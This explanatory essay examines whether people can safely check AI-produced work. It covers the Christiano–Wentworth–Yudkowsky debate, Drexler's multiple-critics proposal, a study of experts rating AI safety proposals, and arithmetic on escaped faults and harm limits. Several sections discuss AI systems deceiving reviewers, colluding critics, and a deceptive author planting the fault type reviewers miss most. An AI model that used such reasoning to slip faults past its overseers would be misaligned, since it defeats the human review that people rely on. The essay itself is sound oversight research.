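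In 2022, Paul Christiano, founder of the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, gave the best-known argument for confidence in review. He argued that in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Buyers can test a graphics chip they could never build. They can also judge software without writing it if they can use it, get clear explanations from its author and see good tests.

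Most work does seem to take less effort to review than to produce, but the number of faults that get through depends on what share of them reviewers detect. A reviewer might check a program in a tenth of the time it took to write and still miss 40 percent of the defects.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024) doubts that people can tell good work from bad even when they buy ordinary household goods. Wentworth expects that close investigation of almost any household object, such as a chair or a refrigerator, would turn up faults that make life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes people bend their necks awkwardly, but the soreness comes much later and the cause isn't obvious. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects the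 same problem when people delegate AI safety research to AI, because they won't know what to look for.

One commenter who shares Christiano's view replied that hidden flaws in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if making a better one would be easier than noticing them. Another pointed out that anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. Wentworth answered that products usually have some properties that are easy to check, but that these rarely include everything that matters. Wentworth argued that people can't safely delegate the work of making an AI system safe if even one property necessary for their survival is hard to check. Examples of such properties include whether the system is deceiving people and whether it is building another AI.

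Both sides could be right about household goods. People gain enormously from buying things they can't make, even if many of those things have faults they never notice. The benefits outweigh the faults when the worst outcome is a sore neck, but that gives little reassurance about products in which a single missed fault could be disastrous.

Some people cite P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science, to support the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The conjecture implies that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems that they can't quickly solve. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but a very large one can be extremely hard to fill in. Wentworth objects that the class NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so the conjecture has no bearing on how many real problems have easy-to-check answers. It isn't easy to check which refrigerator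 will serve someone best, for example, because nobody can write down a test for the right answer.

### Letting other AI systems find the faults

Christiano accepts that an attacker can concentrate on hiding one fault while the defender has to search everywhere. But in Christiano's view, other AI systems could help look for faults, and people would only have to judge whether each reported fault was real. It is usually easy to confirm a reported vulnerability, even though it is very hard to tell whether a program has one. Christiano challenged critics to find a vulnerability that people could not confirm even with an explanation.

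Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common, and suggested looking at contests for writing deceptive code. The evidence from those contests is mixed. Wheeler found that the published explanations of four vote-counting programs were wrong or misleading, which shows that explanations are not always reliable but also that a reviewer can detect when they are wrong.

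In software, a critic can often prove a fault exists by supplying an input that triggers it. But a critic of MCAS would have needed simulator tests with realistic alarms to prove that pilots might not respond within four seconds.

Confirming reported faults also can't show that none are left, and the developers who started from GPT-4's reviews added very little to its list.

Drexler proposes using many different critics, any one of which could expose a bad design. They would be less likely to collude to deceive people if they had different training, information and goals, and kept no memory between tasks. Drexler lists similarity as a condition that makes collusion easier, so several copies of one model would be a poor choice. They would be a poor choice even without collusion, since five runs of Muse Spark found less than half as many bugs as independent reviewers would have.

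### Outputs too powerful to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic than Wentworth. He thinks no AI output that people can check would be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. A powerful AI would consider options that never occur to people, and people couldn't predict the results of its plans by reading them because the world is too complicated.

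In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky writes that people might solve the problem with 100 years and unlimited retries. He argues that they instead have to succeed "on the first critical try", because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it.

Christiano replied that no single output has to save the world. AI systems could make many smaller contributions, such as suggesting research ideas, finding problems with them and demonstrating the dangers of other AI. Christiano expected AI to speed up safety research considerably before it became catastrophically dangerous. If so, reviewers would spend some years checking papers and programs like those they already know, and could apply what they learned to harder ones.

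The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026 shows that people can be confident in an output far too long for them to read. But the proof had to establish only a two-line statement. It is not a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim, which is about plans for acting in the world, because such plans have no comparable statement to check.

### How the positions have changed

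Wentworth argued in 2024 that people who hire a programmer could in principle demand a formal proof that the code is correct and secure, but that stating what they want formally takes at least as much work as writing the code. This argument is weaker now because, in Anthropic's project with 123 libraries, the developers' existing tests supplied much of what the formal statements needed. Wentworth also argued that security experts would distrust the assumptions behind a proof, and that objection still applies.

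Drexler revisited the proposal in 2023. Language models combined many abilities in one system, which weakened the argument that specialized services would be simpler to build than a general agent. He now thought that people would probably build such agents, though he still considered services safer. He also worried that language models, which can imitate many kinds of people, could imitate dangerous ones.

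It is harder to say how Christiano's views have developed. According to a commenter on Wentworth's post, Christiano withdrew from public discussion of AI safety after joining the US government, so the arguments from 2022 may be out of date.

### Experts judging research proposals

Christiano thought that even ideas about AI safety were easier to check than to come up with, though he accepted that there was less objective evidence in such fields. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) have since provided some in *TASTE*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

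Before discussion, two researchers who compared the same proposals preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterward. Agreement was higher, at 68 percent, for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers favored the same proposal 77 percent of the time. Of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing that proposal 60 percent of the time. None of the others did clearly better than chance.

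These figures measure agreement, and people can agree and be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

By this formula, researchers who agree 53 percent of the time are right about 62 percent of the time, and those who agree 77 percent of the time are right about 87 percent. They are right less often if they share misconceptions. However, Baig and colleagues believe their method slightly understates agreement on the 92 pairs.

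Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 percent of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would help with both. In another 23 percent, they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work on other AI systems, and rereading the proposal wouldn't settle that. In 21 percent, they weighed qualities like importance and novelty differently.

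A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and that the AI models couldn't search the web. The researchers might do better with more time, and the models with web search. Choosing between two proposals is also a different task from finding a fault in one, and a poor choice here would at worst waste a few months of work.

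The results suggest that expert approval is weak evidence of quality when no test can settle the question, which is the case for much of the safety research that people hope to delegate to AI. They don't refute Christiano, because writing an excellent proposal may be even harder than judging one.

### How many faults escape, and how much harm they do

Suppose AI services produce 10,000 artifacts a year, 1 percent of them have a severe fault, and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. The number of severe faults that escape each year is

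10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.80) = 20.

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 severe faults, 20 escape. With ten times as many artifacts and the same fault and catch rates, 200 escape. To keep the number at 20, reviewers would have to catch 98 percent of severe faults, or AI services would have to produce them a tenth as often.

This assumes that the number of reviewers grows with the number of artifacts. If reviewers can still examine only 10,000 of the 100,000 artifacts, and the rest go into use unreviewed, 20 faults remain in the reviewed artifacts and 900 in the others.

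The total harm depends on how much damage the missed faults do. Suppose 999 in every 1,000 severe faults cost $100,000 each and the other costs $10 billion. The average is about $10.1 million, and the rare $10 billion fault accounts for 99 percent of that. If reviewers miss 20 severe faults a year, losses in a typical year are $2 million, but the expected annual loss is about $200 million.

Experience would be a poor guide to this risk. If each escaped fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, a company with 20 escaped faults a year has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without such a loss (0.999²⁰⁰), and most companies would conclude that their reviews worked well. With 200 escaped faults a year, the chance falls to 14 percent.

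Expected harm can rise even when the detection rate rises. Suppose reviewers catch every $100,000 fault but none of the $10 billion ones. Their detection rate is 99.9 percent, but the expected loss is $1 billion a year, five times what it would be if they caught 80 percent of each kind.

### When the author chooses the fault

The overall detection rate would be even less informative if an AI service deceived its reviewers. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of severe fault, and reviewers catch 88 percent of nine kinds but only 8 percent of the tenth. Their overall rate is 80 percent, but a deceptive author who knows their weakness will choose the tenth kind and succeed 92 percent of the time. One planted fault among 100 accidental ones would barely change the overall rate, so nobody would be warned by it.

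An AI that plants faults is in a weaker position if it has to succeed many times. Even if reviewers have only an 8 percent chance of catching each fault, they have an 81 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 (1 − 0.92²⁰). If they recognized that fault as deliberate, they could withdraw the model and recheck everything it had made. One commenter argued similarly in reply to Wentworth that developers who catch an AI deceiving them learn something about their training methods and can change those methods.

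But this won't work if reviewers think the planted fault was accidental, or if the first fault they miss does all the damage.

### Limits that do not depend on finding the fault

Some precautions reduce harm even when every reviewer misses a fault. Drexler mentions limits on a system's actions and side effects, and monitoring after release.

A small first release exposes fewer people to a fault. Suppose a company gives a program to 1 percent of its users first, and 90 percent of the harmful faults show up during this trial. If the harm is proportional to the number of users, the company can expect

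0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109,

or about 11 percent of the harm it would have caused by releasing the program to everyone. The xz backdoor did little damage partly because Freund noticed it while it was still mostly in test versions of Linux. A trial is much less useful against a fault that waits for a particular date or a secret key, since the program behaves normally until then.

Engineers can't release a bridge to 1 percent of its users first, as they can with software, but they can keep people away from it while they work on it. Closing the road under the Miami bridge would have saved the people in the cars even if FIGG, which designed the bridge, had never found its errors.

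Being able to undo a change limits how long a fault can do harm. If a faulty program costs its owners $10,000 an hour, and they take five hours to notice the fault and one hour to restore the old version, they lose $60,000. Engineers can't restore an earlier version of a finished chip that has a trojan in it. Restoring old software doesn't undo every effect either; for example, it doesn't make a stolen password secret again.

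Restricted permissions protect against both accidents and sabotage. Boeing's redesigned MCAS stops moving the stabilizer before pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft with the column, whatever activated it. People still have to check that the restriction is right and that nothing can get around it, but this is usually much less work than checking the whole artifact. The main drawback is that many artifacts need dangerous permissions to be useful. MCAS had to be able to move the stabilizer, and a program that controls logins has to be able to let people in.

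Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but it helps only if someone responds in time. In Florida, people watched the cracks for 19 days without closing the road. After the first 737 MAX crash, the aircraft kept flying under a revised emergency procedure until the second crash.

Restricted permissions are more valuable than monitoring or reversibility against the rare faults that account for most of the expected harm, because they can work before anything has gone wrong. But they also limit the good an AI's output can do, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to them too. A plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI might not work within limits strict enough to make it safe.
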